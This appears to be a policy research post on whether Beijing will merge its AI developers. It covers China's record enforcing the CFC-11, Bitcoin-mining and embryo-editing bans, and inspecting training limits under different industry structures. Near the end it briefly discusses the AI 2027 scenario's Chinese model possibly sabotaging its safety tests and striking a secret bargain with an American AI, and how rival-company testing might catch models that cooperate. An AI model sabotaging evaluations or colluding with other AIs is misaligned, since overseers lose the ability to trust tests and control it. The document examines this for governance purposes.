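A security shock is the most plausible trigger for a single national project. Anthropic's Mythos has already alarmed Chinese officials, and The Straits Times reports that Zhou Hongyi, the founder of the cybersecurity company 360, said China needs its own Mythos. Officials have also discussed restricting who can fund AI start-ups and investigated whether start-ups that moved abroad had broken export laws. If an American model disabled part of China's power grid, leaders might decide they could no longer wait for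 a private company to catch up.

But Beijing could respond less drastically and still get some protection without running the companies. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* imagines several futures. In one, Beijing starts testing models for hacking ability before release. In another, Ding Xuexiang implies in a speech that developers should share breakthrough models. That arrangement is based on Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic let selected organisations use Mythos to find flaws in their software.

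A widening compute gap with the United States would be a more lasting reason for China to pool its chips. CSIS argues that China's total number of chips matters less than whether it can gather enough for at least one developer to match the Americans. When CSIS made this argument, the largest American cluster had about 100,000 chips, and it thought China could already match that. The largest American site now has about nine times as much compute as China's largest measured site. If models need clusters of that size, no Chinese company could build one in China without taking chips from other companies.

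Beijing already has a partial mechanism for concentrating computing power. Since 2022 it has been developing a national network meant to pool computing capacity from many datacenters, like an electricity grid. Such a network could give one developer priority over the others while leaving all of them independent. The Five-Year Plan also calls for "extraordinary measures" to achieve technological self-reliance.

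An American national project could push Beijing to start one too, since Chinese leaders would find it hard to explain why they had left their own effort divided. American politicians may make an American project more likely by assuming that China is already coordinated. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded in a joint report that China releases open-weight models as a deliberate strategy, "backed by state policy and capital", and recommended building an American alternative. State support for a release strategy is different from a merged research programme, but if the American government confused the two, it might start its own merger in response.

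Chinese leaders could also come to share AI 2027's view of the technology. Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist has called AI that improves itself "a very plain idea". jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies now take AGI seriously but not yet superintelligence. If they came to believe a short lead could become permanent, they would have a much better reason to accept a merger.

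### The case that it will not

Competition has produced good results for Beijing. Chinese developers are only a few months behind American ones with a small fraction of the computing power, and a leader who merged them would risk that progress on an organisation that might not work. If one company chooses a bad training method today, the others can continue with better ones, whereas in a single project everyone could make the same mistake. The state now steers many companies without choosing one, an approach that *China's Approach to AI* (Yu, 2026) aptly calls "managed pluralism".

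*Forged in a Knife Fight* (Lin, 2026) describes the domestic competition as brutal. Xi's complaint about provinces copying each other could become an argument for fewer companies. But reducing the field to four or five large developers would solve most of that problem without creating a single national project.

Other cities besides Hangzhou have reasons to resist a central site. Wuhan wants to become the place where embodied AI develops, and Chongqing has just issued its own five-year AI plan, according to Xinhua's *China's AI evolving fast from pilot to application* (2026). Officials who have spent money on local AI companies would lose jobs, tax revenue and prestige to whichever province got the site.

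The companies are also becoming harder to take over as more of them sell shares to the public. Zhipu and MiniMax have already done so, and *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split* (Peng, 2026) reported that the video-generation business Kling was considering a $1 billion listing. Nationalization would frighten investors across the technology sector just as the developers need much more money for datacenters. Beijing would also bear some of the losses, because state investors now own parts of these companies.

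A central project would also conflict with current policy. *Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, 2026) describes officials as intent on widespread domestic use that they can monitor and steer. The German Marshall Fund's *China's Next Technology Push* interprets the Five-Year Plan similarly. On December 1, Xinhua reported that AI's "overall penetration rate" in key industries had passed 80%, and that the state planner intended to prioritise uses such as mining and disaster response. The 80% figure is hard to interpret, because a factory that uses AI for one small task could count as much as one that relies on it throughout. But the planner's priorities require chips in many places, and sending 80% of new chips to one research site would leave few for factories and hospitals.

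Through 2027, these arguments outweigh the case for consolidation. A full merger would require Beijing to abandon an economic policy it reaffirmed this month and to treat private companies in a way it has not in any of its recent technology programmes. The arguments are weaker for later years because a serious attack or a two-year gap could change leaders' priorities within weeks.

Partial consolidation is more likely than the single national project in AI 2027. Beijing could give one company first access to Huawei's chips, or have Huawei coordinate a secret AI project, as it reportedly does for lithography, while the other developers continued their own work. China's leading model might then be much stronger, but an agreement would still have to cover a dozen companies.

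### Signs to watch

A sign is informative if it would be much more common with a merger under way than without one. If a reader starts with a 5% chance that Beijing is merging the industry, a sign ten times as likely with a merger as without one should raise the estimate to about 34%. A sign only twice as likely should raise it to about 10%, and one equally likely either way should not change it.

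Some events would lower the estimate. If DeepSeek lists in 2027 and Liang Wenfeng keeps control, or if new companies continue to train large models with Chinese chips, a merger becomes less likely. The signs in favour of one, starting with those that should change a reader's mind the most, are:

1. **Rivals share unreleased weights or divide up a training run.** Competing developers would rarely do this by choice. Renting chips from a competitor's cloud does not count, because it is ordinary business.
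2. **An official order names a lead developer and tells others to contribute staff or chips.** A published order would be nearly conclusive by itself. It ranks second because Beijing would probably keep it secret, and a leaked version might be false.
3. **Several leading developers stop releasing competing models within a few months of each other.** A chip shortage could have the same effect, so this is stronger evidence if the companies are still receiving chips.
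4. **Most new Chinese-made chips go to one buyer.** Other companies would report delays or cancelled orders. One large purchase, like DeepSeek's, is not enough.
5. **A site with several hundred thousand H100-equivalents appears without a known commercial user.** It could be a secret state laboratory instead of a merger.
6. **Senior researchers from rival companies join the same institute or stop publishing at about the same time.** Companies often poach staff and keep research private, so the timing matters more than the number of people.
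7. **DeepSeek and Moonshot abandon their listings, or the state buys control of one of them.** Officials might block a listing for financial or security reasons, as they did with Ant.
8. **Beijing tightens its rules on travel, exports or foreign investment.** It has done all of this while leaving the companies separate.
9. **Leaders talk about AGI or the "whole-nation system".** They have already done both without merging any developers.

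## Checking how well Beijing has enforced past bans

If China's AI industry stays divided, Beijing will have to make many separate developers and datacenter owners obey in order to keep a promise to limit AI. It has tried to stop scattered actors before, with mixed results. Emissions of CFC-11, a banned chemical that destroys ozone, rose and then fell back within about 18 months of foreign scientists exposing the increase. Bitcoin mining has continued despite a national ban in 2021. A court sent a Shenzhen researcher to prison for editing the genes of human embryos, but only after three children had been born.

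| | CFC-11 | Bitcoin mining | Editing human embryos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | No production after 2010 | National ban in 2021 | Health ministry rules from 2003 |
| Who had to obey | About 50 licensed chemical companies and many small foam makers | Companies and individuals, with anything from a few machines to a huge farm | Roughly 500 licensed fertility clinics, and research laboratories |
| How breaches came to light | Measurements of the air | Location data from mining pools | A reporter's discovery and the researcher's own announcement |
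| Time before exposure | About five years | Under a year | About two years |
| Time to correct | About 18 months | Not corrected by late 2025 | Days to halt the work, 13 months to convict |

### CFC-11

CFC-11 is a gas that makes the bubbles in insulating foam. China joined the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, in 1991, and had to end CFC production by 2010. Yang (2024) reports in *China's enforcement of international environmental agreements* that only about 50 companies still legally produce ozone-depleting chemicals, and officials inspect them often. The foam makers that use such chemicals are smaller and there are far more of them, so inspecting them all as strictly would cost too much.

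Scientists can detect violations of this ban from other countries, because the gas spreads through the whole atmosphere and lasts for decades. Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018), in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, found three signs of new production:

- The concentration of CFC-11 fell only about half as fast in 2015–2017 as it had between 2002 and 2012.
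- The difference in concentration between the Northern and Southern Hemispheres grew by 50%, which pointed to a northern source.
- At the Mauna Loa Observatory in Hawaii, CFC-11 began to rise and fall together with industrial gases that come largely from eastern Asia.

Emissions had risen by an estimated 13,000 tonnes a year, or about 25%, while countries reported almost no production. Changes in air circulation could account for up to half of the rise. Old foam and demolished buildings were an unlikely explanation, because they would have had to start leaking much faster.

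A second team, led by Matthew Rigby of the University of Bristol, used stations closer to China and four separate models. Caixin's *In Depth* (2019) reported that the team traced 40% to 60% of the global increase to eastern China, mainly Shandong and Hebei provinces. Emissions there had risen by about 7,000 tonnes a year, give or take 3,000. The method could not identify individual factories.

Investigators found the factories by ordinary means. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, contacted 25 foam companies and suppliers through online marketplaces. Of the 21 that replied, 18 admitted using CFC-11. The group's *Blowing It* (2018) described this as common practice across the industry, and the group later found the chemical in foam samples from three of the companies. The New York Times' *In a high-stakes environmental whodunit, many clues point to China* described Xingfu,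 a town in Shandong with around 1,700 businesses making cooking and refrigeration equipment. The owner of one refrigerator factory there said he had chosen the cheaper chemical to survive, and that nobody had come to check.

Other regulations had made cheating more profitable. The government wanted better-insulated buildings, which increased demand for foam, while also reducing the supply of the main legal substitute for CFC-11. As the substitute's price rose, some foam makers turned to the black market. A limit on AI training could have a similar effect, since an illegal training run is worth more when competitors have stopped.

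Officials in Shandong already knew about illegal CFC-11 production. In 2012 they closed a plant that had made 1,100 tonnes in 11 months, and a provincial environment office described "quite vigorous" illegal production in 2016. But other countries learned of the rise in emissions from scientists. In Hebei, factory workers told the Environmental Investigation Agency that they received warnings before central government inspections and hid their materials.

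### Denial and crackdown

China's government disputed the accusations while acting on them. At a treaty meeting in July 2018, its delegate denounced the campaigners' report as baseless. By November its representatives had admitted that China's monitoring of ozone-depleting chemicals was "extremely weak", but in May 2019 the environment ministry still said it had found no large-scale illegal use. A foreign government would have struggled to tell whether Beijing was protecting the violators or had failed to find them.

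The inspections found little illegal activity. According to the *Report of China on progress made in the monitoring and management system* (2019), which the UN Environment Programme circulated for the Chinese government, officials inspected 1,172 companies in 2018 and fined six of them a total of 1.4 million yuan (about $200,000). In 2018 and 2019 they also destroyed three illegal plants, where they found about 43 tonnes of CFC-11, less than 1% of the estimated annual increase in eastern China's CFC-11 emissions.

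Hu Jianxin, a Peking University professor who advises policymakers, told Caixin that the foreign estimate was implausibly high. Most CFC-11 stays in the foam at first, so 7,000 tonnes of emissions could imply tens of thousands of tonnes of illegal use, and Hu doubted that the market could absorb that much. But measured emissions fell when enforcement tightened, which makes it unlikely that the original rise was an error in the models.

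*A decline in global CFC-11 emissions during 2018−2019* (Montzka, Dutton and colleagues, 2021) found that global emissions of the gas fell 26% in one year, returning to their 2008–2012 level. Eastern China accounted for about 60% of the decline from the 2014–2017 average, though that estimate has a wide margin of error. CIRES, an American research institute whose scientists worked on the study, called the case the first known substantive violation of the Montreal Protocol.

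Foreign exposure probably sped up the correction, but illegal production may already have been declining. Emissions of carbon tetrachloride, the main raw material for CFC-11, began falling in eastern China one or two years before emissions of CFC-11 itself. The government had also tightened its controls on carbon tetrachloride in January 2018, four months before the first study came out.

Of the government's measures, its control of that raw material, carbon tetrachloride, offers the most useful comparison with AI. Only 16 Chinese companies produced it as a by-product. From June 2019 the environment ministry stationed inspectors at all 16 every day and ordered the companies to install equipment that continuously measured their output. Watching 16 suppliers is much easier than checking every foam workshop. AI chips could be monitored in a similar way because few companies make them, although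 smugglers have already brought hundreds of thousands into China.

The ban also could not undo past production. By the start of 2020, illegal production had added between 90,000 and 725,000 tonnes of CFC-11 to the world's stock of foam, which will leak it for many years. A model trained in breach of an AI agreement would likewise remain usable after the developer stopped training.

### Bitcoin mining

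Bitcoin mining is the closest physical comparison to AI because it also needs specialised chips, somewhere to put them and cheap electricity. Miners' computers repeatedly guess the answer to a mathematical puzzle, and the first miner to find one earns new bitcoins. Hashrate is the number of guesses per second, and one exahash per second (EH/s) is a billion billion guesses a second.

China once had about three-quarters of the world's Bitcoin mining power. In May 2021 a State Council committee called for a crackdown, citing financial risk, and provinces began closing mining sites. The state planner and other agencies published a nationwide ban that September. It covered both companies with warehouses of machines and people with a few at home.

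The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, a university research group, infers where mining takes place in four steps:

1. Miners join pools, which combine their computing power and share the rewards. The pool's server sees the internet address of each miner that connects.
2. Each participating pool adds up its hashrate by country and sends Cambridge the totals, without the addresses.
3. Cambridge checks the totals against public data and combines them. Its sample covered between 32% and 38% of the world's hashrate.
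4. Cambridge assumes that the rest of the world's miners are distributed in the same way.

The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Methodology* acknowledges two serious weaknesses in its data. The participating mining pools were mostly of Chinese origin, and miners can disguise their location with a virtual private network (VPN) or a proxy server. For example, the data gave Germany and Ireland substantial shares, although Cambridge knew of no significant mining in either country.

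China's measured share of bitcoin mining fell from 34.3% in June 2021 to zero in July, according to *China can't seem to stop bitcoin mining* (2022) in the industry newsletter Crypto Long & Short. It stayed at zero in August and jumped to 22.3% in September. In *Bitcoin mining* (2022), the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance considered it unlikely that miners could have built so many hidden sites in a month. Many had probably kept mining through foreign proxies and later felt safe enough to use Chinese ones, so the drop to zero mostly reflected miners hiding their location.

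The ban still stopped a lot of mining. The world's total hashrate can be estimated from the Bitcoin network even when miners disguise their locations. It fell to 57 EH/s on June 27, 2021, less than a third of its level before the ban. Daily figures are noisy, but only a mass shutdown could explain a drop this large. Many machines then went abroad. The American share of the hashrate rose from 22% in June to 35% in August, and Kazakhstan's reached 18%.

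By January 2022 China's share was 21.1%, or about 40 EH/s going by Cambridge's figures. It had been 41 EH/s in June 2021, when the shutdown was already under way. Mining machines of that period typically used 40 to 60 joules per trillion guesses, so hidden miners in China may have been using around 2 gigawatts. AI 2027 gives the CDZ the same amount of power in February 2027. Chinese miners apparently hid that much by spreading it across many small sites, some off the public grid.

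Bitcoin mining has continued in China. Reuters' *Bitcoin mining in China rebounds, defying 2021 ban* reported that the country's share of bitcoin mining was 14% at the end of October 2025, while another data company estimated 15% to 20%. Canaan, which makes mining machines, earned 2.8% of its revenue in China in 2022 and 30.3% in 2024. These sales are good independent evidence of mining there, because a VPN cannot disguise where a company's customers are. China never banned making or selling the machines, so miners could still buy them legally.

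Industry sources told TheEnergyMag's *Miner Weekly* (2025) that much of the mining was in Xinjiang. A miner there told Reuters that the region produces more electricity than it can send elsewhere. An employee of a machine maker also blamed local governments that had built too many datacenters and needed the income. These governments might be tempted to rent idle AI chips to a developer without asking many questions.

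Xiao Yi, the Party secretary of Fuzhou in Jiangxi province, gave a cryptocurrency mining company subsidies and electricity, and had subordinates disguise its power use in official statistics. The company used about a tenth of the city's electricity. A court sentenced Xiao to life in prison in 2023 for bribery and abuse of power. The case shows that Beijing can punish such protection severely once it finds out, but the company had operated for years while Xiao helped to hide it.

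### Edited embryos

He Jiankui, a researcher at a public university in Shenzhen, wanted to create children resistant to HIV by disabling the CCR5 gene. Health ministry rules from 2003 already prohibited clinics from altering the genes of embryos meant for pregnancy, but had no criminal penalties of their own. Provincial investigators later found that He had begun assembling a team in June 2016, used a forged ethics approval and recruited eight couples.

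On November 25, 2018, MIT Technology Review revealed the project after finding documents in a Chinese registry of clinical trials. He then announced the birth of twin girls in online videos. Several American scientists had known about his plans or the pregnancy, but none had made it public.

The authorities acted quickly once the case was public. Within four days, the science ministry ordered the work to stop, and the university fired He in January 2019. That December, a Shenzhen court sentenced him to three years in prison, fined him 3 million yuan, and gave two colleagues lesser sentences. Prosecutors had to charge them with practising medicine illegally because no law specifically made editing embryos for pregnancy a crime. A third child was born in 2019, from a pregnancy that had begun before the order to stop.

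The law changed more slowly. A new civil code, in force since January 2021, requires research on human genes and embryos to follow the law and respect ethical limits. An amendment to the criminal law that took effect in March 2021 allows up to seven years in prison for implanting an edited embryo. No further Chinese case is publicly known, which is some evidence of deterrence, but anyone who repeated the experiment would now have a strong reason to keep it secret.

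Officials learned about this breach largely because He Jiankui wanted to be famous. A company that trained a forbidden model to get ahead of its competitors would gain nothing by announcing it. An AI limit would need criminal penalties from the start, along with protection for employees who report violations. China had neither for embryo editing in 2018. It now has a partial example for ozone-depleting chemicals, a hotline through which chemical producers offer 50,000 to 500,000 yuan for reports of illegal activity.

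### Large companies, small ones and their protectors

The CFC-11 case mostly supports the generalization that China's large companies obey bans and its small ones evade them. The three illegal plants that inspectors found in 2018 and 2019 were all small and hidden, one of them behind a seafood workshop, and Yang sees no sign of a wider return to CFC production among the licensed companies. The largest Bitcoin farms also closed or moved abroad, while smaller ones were better able to hide.

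However, small violators often depended on large suppliers. The illegal plant behind the seafood workshop had 145 tonnes of carbon tetrachloride, probably from a much larger chemical company. Hidden miners bought machines from legal manufacturers. The equivalent in AI would be a small developer secretly renting chips from a well-known cloud company, so officials would need to watch cloud companies' customers as well as the companies' own training runs.

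The CFC-11 and Bitcoin cases show clear local protection of factories and mines that brought jobs or income. There is much less sign of it in the embryo case. He Jiankui's project brought his province international embarrassment and no comparable income, and provincial officials investigated him within weeks. AI developers, like factories, bring jobs and income, and cities already pay to attract them. A provincial leader might help close a small start-up but be much less willing to report a company that employs thousands of people.

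CFC-11 emissions fell rapidly after foreign evidence of them emerged, but Cambridge's data on Bitcoin mining, published in May 2022, led to no lasting correction. One likely reason is that a treaty covered CFC-11. Other governments publicly questioned China's compliance, and Japan suggested that it might find it difficult to keep paying into the fund that helps developing countries comply. No foreign government had a comparable reason to complain about Bitcoin mining. Foam makers also had a legal, though expensive, substitute for CFC-11, while nothing legal replaced the income from mining.

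If this explanation is right, Beijing would enforce an AI agreement with the United States more seriously than a purely domestic rule, as long as American officials could detect violations and tell Beijing where to look. Two cases are too few to establish this, and CFC-11 production went unnoticed abroad for about five years despite a treaty.

The three cases probably make Chinese enforcement look worse than it is, because each is known for a failure. China also closed its legal CFC industry on schedule, which attracted much less attention. But any undiscovered violations would make enforcement look better than it is, and China did not start planning a network to monitor ozone-depleting chemicals in the air until 2019.

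### How AI differs

Training a frontier model is far more expensive than making CFC-11 in a workshop. Beijing would have to watch perhaps a dozen developers, all already known to it, and a limited number of datacenters large enough for the work. In this respect AI is more like the 50 licensed chemical producers than the foam industry. A training run also normally needs thousands of chips with fast connections between them, while a Bitcoin machine works just as well alone. Developers who split their chips among many small sites to avoid inspectors would lose much of their efficiency.

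This advantage would shrink over time. If the compute needed for a given capability keeps halving every eight months, as Egan's figure suggests, a model that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 1,600 after four years. Many more companies could eventually break an agreement that set a fixed limit on capability, and enforcing it would become more like policing foam makers. An agreement that slowed research would slow this trend but probably not stop it.

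AI training is also harder to detect from abroad. It releases no distinctive gas and does not add to a public total as Bitcoin mining does. Satellite images can reveal a large datacenter, but not whether its chips are training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions. Foreign scientists discovered the CFC-11 problem without China's permission, but much of the equivalent evidence for AI would have to come from inspectors or monitoring devices inside China.

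Late enforcement is much less useful against AI models because they can be copied. Officials can seize a barrel of CFC-11 or unplug a mining machine, but a developer that has finished a forbidden model can copy the weights to another site in hours, and punishing the company would not remove the copies. Correcting the CFC-11 problem took about 18 months after it was exposed, which was fast enough to avoid a substantial delay in the ozone layer's recovery. Chinese developers are only months behind the American frontier, so one that trained in secret for 18 months could take the lead long before officials stopped it.

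## Working out what the assumed structure does to a predicted agreement

If Beijing merged its AI companies, it could stop the country's frontier research with one order and restart it just as easily. Separate companies are harder to stop, but foreigners can learn much more about what they are doing. By assuming a merger, AI 2027 therefore makes an agreement look easier for Beijing to enforce than it would be with the real industry, but makes Beijing's commitment to it harder to believe.

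Both points concern what Beijing can do, not whether its leaders want a limit. A government with perfect control over its developers could still refuse to sign.

### Four possible structures

Suppose an agreement bans training runs above a certain size for one year and lets foreign inspectors check compliance. The table compares how this would work under four possible ways of organising China's AI industry. The restart times are rough guesses.

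| | One national project | A few large firms under close state supervision | Many competing firms | Competing firms beside a secret state project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who gives the order to stop | The top leadership, through one director | A ministry or regulator with officials in each firm | Several agencies, relying on provinces for much of the checking | Regulators for the firms, a military or security body for the project |
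| Who must obey | One organisation with a main site and some smaller ones | Four or five firms with a few dozen sites | About a dozen developers, plus the cloud companies and landlords they rent from | The same firms and one hidden organisation |
| What foreign inspectors can see | The outside of the main site, and the inside only by invitation | Accounts, customers and published models | The same evidence from more firms, plus complaints from rivals | A lot about the firms and perhaps nothing about the project |
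| How fast work could restart | Days | Days to weeks | Weeks, at different times in different firms | The project may never have stopped |
| Who would resist | Project managers and the armed forces | The firms and the officials who supervise them | Founders, investors and city governments | All of these, plus the security services |

In a national project, an order to stop work has to pass through only one director. But the project could also resume within days without any customer or shareholder noticing, because the researchers live beside the datacenter, the weights are already on its servers, and the chips have few other uses.

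A national project would also be hard to inspect. The isolation that protects AI 2027's main site from American hackers would limit what an inspector could learn. If the armed forces used the site too, Beijing might have good reasons to refuse a visit even while obeying the ban, so Washington could not tell from a refusal whether China was breaking it.

A restart is more dangerous if one organisation controls most of the chips. A project with two-thirds of China's chips would do research about 1.8 times as fast as a company with a fifth of them, by Kokotajlo's rough rule for how compute affects research speed. He told Lawfare that the danger grows while an agreement lasts. If the world built 100 times as much compute in the meantime, a new race would go about ten times as fast. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, calls such a stock of chips "dry tinder".

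One advantage of concentration for a foreign government is that a single site is easy to threaten. Kokotajlo thinks it plausible that countries would start firing missiles at each other's datacenters if a deal collapsed. If 60% of China's compute were in one place, Beijing would have more to lose by breaking its promise, which would make the promise more believable. But the same weakness might tempt Washington to strike first.

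A few large firms under close supervision look like a reasonable compromise, because Beijing could put officials in all of them and foreigners could still examine their products and accounts. The main weakness is that an official who has spent years helping a company succeed may defend it when it breaks a rule, as Chinese regulators do in two of the scenarios that keep the companies separate. Beijing could also secretly tell all of the firms to resume.

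With many competing firms, officials have to watch cloud companies and datacenter landlords as well as developers, and some cities would protect local employers. On the other hand, these firms leave evidence that a sealed project would not:

- Filings show which models a company wants to offer the public, although they do not cover private research.
- The accounts of listed companies show sudden spending on chips or rented compute.
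- Customers notice when a company's models improve, or when the service slows down because the chips are busy elsewhere.
- Competitors that have obeyed the ban have a reason to report one that hasn't.

None of this proves that a company is obeying. It gives inspectors places to look, and much of it is available without Beijing's permission.

An agreement to stop training would be hardest to police if China had a secret state project alongside its competing firms. Beijing could let inspectors into every commercial datacenter to confirm that training had stopped, and their report would be accurate but misleading, because the secret project could still be running. The ban might even help that project by freeing up experienced researchers at the companies. The evidence reviewed so far is consistent with both this structure and one with only competing firms.

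### How many sites inspectors would have to cover

China has about 1.8 million H100-equivalents inside the country, and a merger would make them simpler to inspect. Suppose a forbidden training run needs 100,000 of them, and developers can link several sites together. Inspectors then have to leave fewer than 100,000 uncovered, which means covering about 95% of the total.

The example compares two industries. In the merged one, a single site has 60% of the compute, as in AI 2027. In the dispersed one, the largest site has 7%, roughly the share of the largest measured site in China today. Every other site has 1% of the country's compute, or 18,000 H100-equivalents, a size invented for illustration.

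| Share of compute to cover | Sites to inspect if one has 60% | Sites to inspect if the largest has 7% |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1 | 54 |
| 90% | 31 | 84 |
| 95% | 36 | 89 |

To reach 95%, inspectors need to cover the main site and 35 small ones in the merged industry, compared with the largest site and 88 small ones in the dispersed industry.

The merger makes a very large difference if inspectors accept 60% coverage, but at 95% it only reduces the number of sites from 89 to 36. Most of the remaining work comes from small sites outside the merger. The dispersed industry would also have more owners, and inspectors would need access, floor plans and staff lists from each.

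Inspectors could make up for much of the disadvantage of a dispersed industry by visiting small sites at random instead of staying at every site, as long as they recognise a forbidden run when they see one. Suppose they have 20 teams, another invented number. One team stays at the largest site, and each of the others visits a different small site every month, chosen at random. A forbidden run spread over small sites would need six of them. In the dispersed industry, the chance that the teams visit at least one of the six is about 76% in the first month and 99% within three months. In the merged industry, it is about 99% in the first month.

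They also need a complete list of sites. A fifth of China's smuggled chips would be about 90,000 H100-equivalents on ChinaTalk's central estimate, or 5% of the country's compute. Leaving that many off the list would use up nearly the whole margin, even if no company hid any legally bought chips. A merger would help here only if it also revealed who had the smuggled chips.

Estimates differ on how much a hidden 5% of compute would matter. AI 2027 estimates that a cluster with 5% of the former compute could do research roughly 5% as fast. Kokotajlo's more recent rule gives about 24%, because it assumes that research speed falls more slowly than compute does. AI 2027's estimate may suit a period when AIs do all the research and chips are the main limit. If the newer rule is closer to the truth, an agreement can tolerate far fewer hidden chips, especially during a long pause in which the monitored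 developers stand still.

Chips that Chinese companies rent abroad would be a separate problem even if the companies merged, because inspectors would need permission from countries such as Malaysia to visit them.

### Why a limit has to bind before release

Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, 2026. If Washington and Beijing had agreed the next day that nobody should use or improve models of that strength, Beijing could have ordered Moonshot to stop, and Moonshot could have obeyed completely. But anyone who had already downloaded the weights could still have trained the model further, removed its safeguards or used its answers to train other models. For the agreement to work, everyone with a copy and enough chips would have had to obey it, not only Moonshot.

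Beijing could apply a limit at several stages:

1. Before training, officials could require a licence for any large run. They would need to know who has enough chips to attempt one.
2. During training, inspectors or monitoring devices could check that the run stays within the limit.
3. After training, testers could examine the model before anyone else gets it. At this stage the company can already copy the weights and use the model for its own research.
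4. After release, Beijing could control the developer's next model, but not the one already published.

China's filing regime and draft export rules mostly apply in the last two stages. A limit on research has to take effect earlier, before the company has a finished model to use in private.

A national project would probably keep its best model weights secret, which would make a limit on publishing weights much easier to enforce. Separate companies have commercial reasons to publish theirs, since free models attract users and developers.

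But published models also help foreign governments verify a limit. In July, British and American government testers measured Kimi K3's hacking ability themselves. If Chinese developers stopped publishing, as Plan A proposes, outsiders would lose one of their best ways to learn what those developers can do. Inspectors would have to gather equivalent evidence inside the datacenters.

### AI 2027's talks with a dispersed industry

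In AI 2027, early talks fail because the United States would rather increase its lead, and later talks fail because neither government trusts the other. Keeping the Chinese companies separate would change how far behind China is and what Beijing would have to do if the talks succeeded, but both obstacles would remain.

In August 2027, American officials rebuff China's approach but ask whether both countries could halt research if somebody found evidence of an AI going rogue.

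OpenBrain has 20% of the world's compute and DeepCent's project has 7.5%, so OpenBrain has about 2.7 times as much. If the strongest Chinese company had only a fifth of the country's chips, OpenBrain would have ten times as much compute as that company. OpenBrain's research advantage would then grow from about 1.6 times to 3 times under Kokotajlo's rule.

A weaker China would want an agreement even more, but the United States would have less reason to grant one. The talks would almost certainly still fail. If they succeeded, Beijing would have to enforce the agreement on several companies, with perhaps only one of them using the stolen Agent-2 model.

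A dispersed industry could have a larger effect two months later, when OpenBrain's oversight committee decides whether to keep using Agent-4. Members who want to continue point out that DeepCent is only two months behind, and in the race ending they win by 6 votes to 4. If the nearest Chinese company were a year behind, two members might well change their minds, which would reverse the result. The United States could then slow down without any promise from China. This would be safer than an agreement that nobody can verify, but the pause could last only as long as the lead did.

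In December 2027 of the slowdown ending, DeepCent has caught up, and diplomats fail to agree on a halt, a joint research project or an inspection body.

A dispersed Chinese industry might not have caught up by then, so Washington would feel less pressure to talk. Each of the three proposals would also be harder to carry out:

- A complete halt would mean switching off chips that serve customers, such as the users of ByteDance's Doubao chatbot, whereas a site devoted to research could close without the public noticing.
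- A joint project would need a Chinese partner. Beijing would have to choose one company or first bring several together, which might start the very merger that AI 2027 assumes.
- An inspection body would need access to more sites and more owners. It would at least have commercial records to compare with what Beijing told it.

The distrust between the governments would remain. In the story, Washington responds to the failed talks by tightening export controls and requiring chips to carry tamper-resistant devices that can report their location. These devices work no matter which company owns the chip, so they would be just as useful with a dispersed industry. They would not cover Huawei's chips.

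In July 2028, DeepCent-2 is free to make its secret bargain with the American AI because it passed China's tests a month earlier, possibly by sabotaging them.

Here a dispersed industry could help China. If DeepSeek's model came under suspicion, Beijing could have Alibaba test it in a datacenter that DeepSeek's model did not protect. As a competitor, Alibaba would be glad to find a fault. This safeguard could still fail if the two models cooperated or if both companies had copied the same flawed American model, but a country with only one developer does not have it. An honest test might have stopped DeepCent-2 before it could make a bargain.

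Replacing the country's chips with treaty-enforcing ones would be harder, though. According to Kokotajlo and colleagues, the two governments need to find only a large majority of the chips. If that means two-thirds, DeepCent's project can reach the target alone, since it has 75% of China's compute. In a dispersed industry where the largest owner has 20% and each of the others has 10%, Beijing needs six owners to cooperate. These shares are illustrative, but relying on several owners would make the early months the most difficult, because any owner could delay in the hope of keeping its old chips longer than its competitors.

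Once most of the chips had been replaced, the number of owners would matter much less, because the AI running on the new chips would enforce the treaty against companies as well as governments.

### Would Chinese companies comply?

Some opponents of an agreement think Beijing would sign it and then let its companies ignore it. Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue this in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, written for the National Institute for Public Policy, an American defence think tank. They expect the American legal system to make companies in the United States comply, while Party members make sure that companies in China do not, so that China catches up while its rivals slow down. As precedents, they cite Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles, the Soviet Union's record on arms control and China's handling of trade agreements.

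The German and Soviet governments broke rules about weapons that they controlled themselves, so those cases resemble a national project or a secret state laboratory more than they resemble Alibaba or DeepSeek. To cheat through its commercial developers, Beijing would have to share the secret with many people. If each company involved had a 10% chance of leaking it in a given year (an invented figure), independently of the others, the chance of a leak that year would be 10% with one company, 41% with five and 72% with twelve. A government that planned to cheat would be wiser to use one secret laboratory and let the commercial companies comply with the agreement.

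CFC-11 emissions fell quickly after foreign scientists exposed illegal production in China. This also counts against the idea that Beijing would never enforce an international rule. However, Beijing had far less to gain from cheap foam made with CFC-11 than it would from being the only country to develop more powerful AI.

Dodge and Hochberg also argue that verification is close to impossible, because the same model can write a legal brief or a phishing campaign and an inspector counting the equipment would see no difference. This is a good objection to a limit on how people use AI, but a limit on training requires less inspection. Inspectors have to know where large groups of chips are and whether they are working together on one run for weeks or months. They do not have to judge every answer a model gives.

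Dodge and Hochberg say that computing time cannot be inspected either, but they call hardware the most visible part of the problem and want the United States to deny China chips. They acknowledge that current controls are leaky. For example, Singapore charged three men in February 2025 over a scheme that allegedly hid the real destination of servers containing restricted Nvidia chips. Such leaks would weaken a treaty, but they also weaken a policy of denial, which has to work without Beijing's help. Dodge and Hochberg disclose that an AI model, Claude 4.7, wrote most of the part of their paper that contains the verification argument.

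Others draw the opposite conclusion from the Party's power and expect compliance to be easier in China than in the United States. Beijing can summon a founder, stop a share sale or keep researchers from leaving the country, often without a court's approval. An American company could sue, lobby Congress or wait for the next election. Beijing could therefore plausibly stop its best-known developers sooner than Washington could stop OpenAI or Anthropic.

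The advantage is smaller for less prominent companies, which can hide behind cloud providers and friendly local officials. It is also little evidence of whether the limit would last. If Congress passed a limit, anyone could read it, and repealing it would take another public vote. Beijing's instruction to refuse American investment became known only through unnamed sources, and it could presumably lapse without any announcement. A presidential order would be easier to reverse than a law, so the United States would have this advantage in durability only if it put the limit into law.

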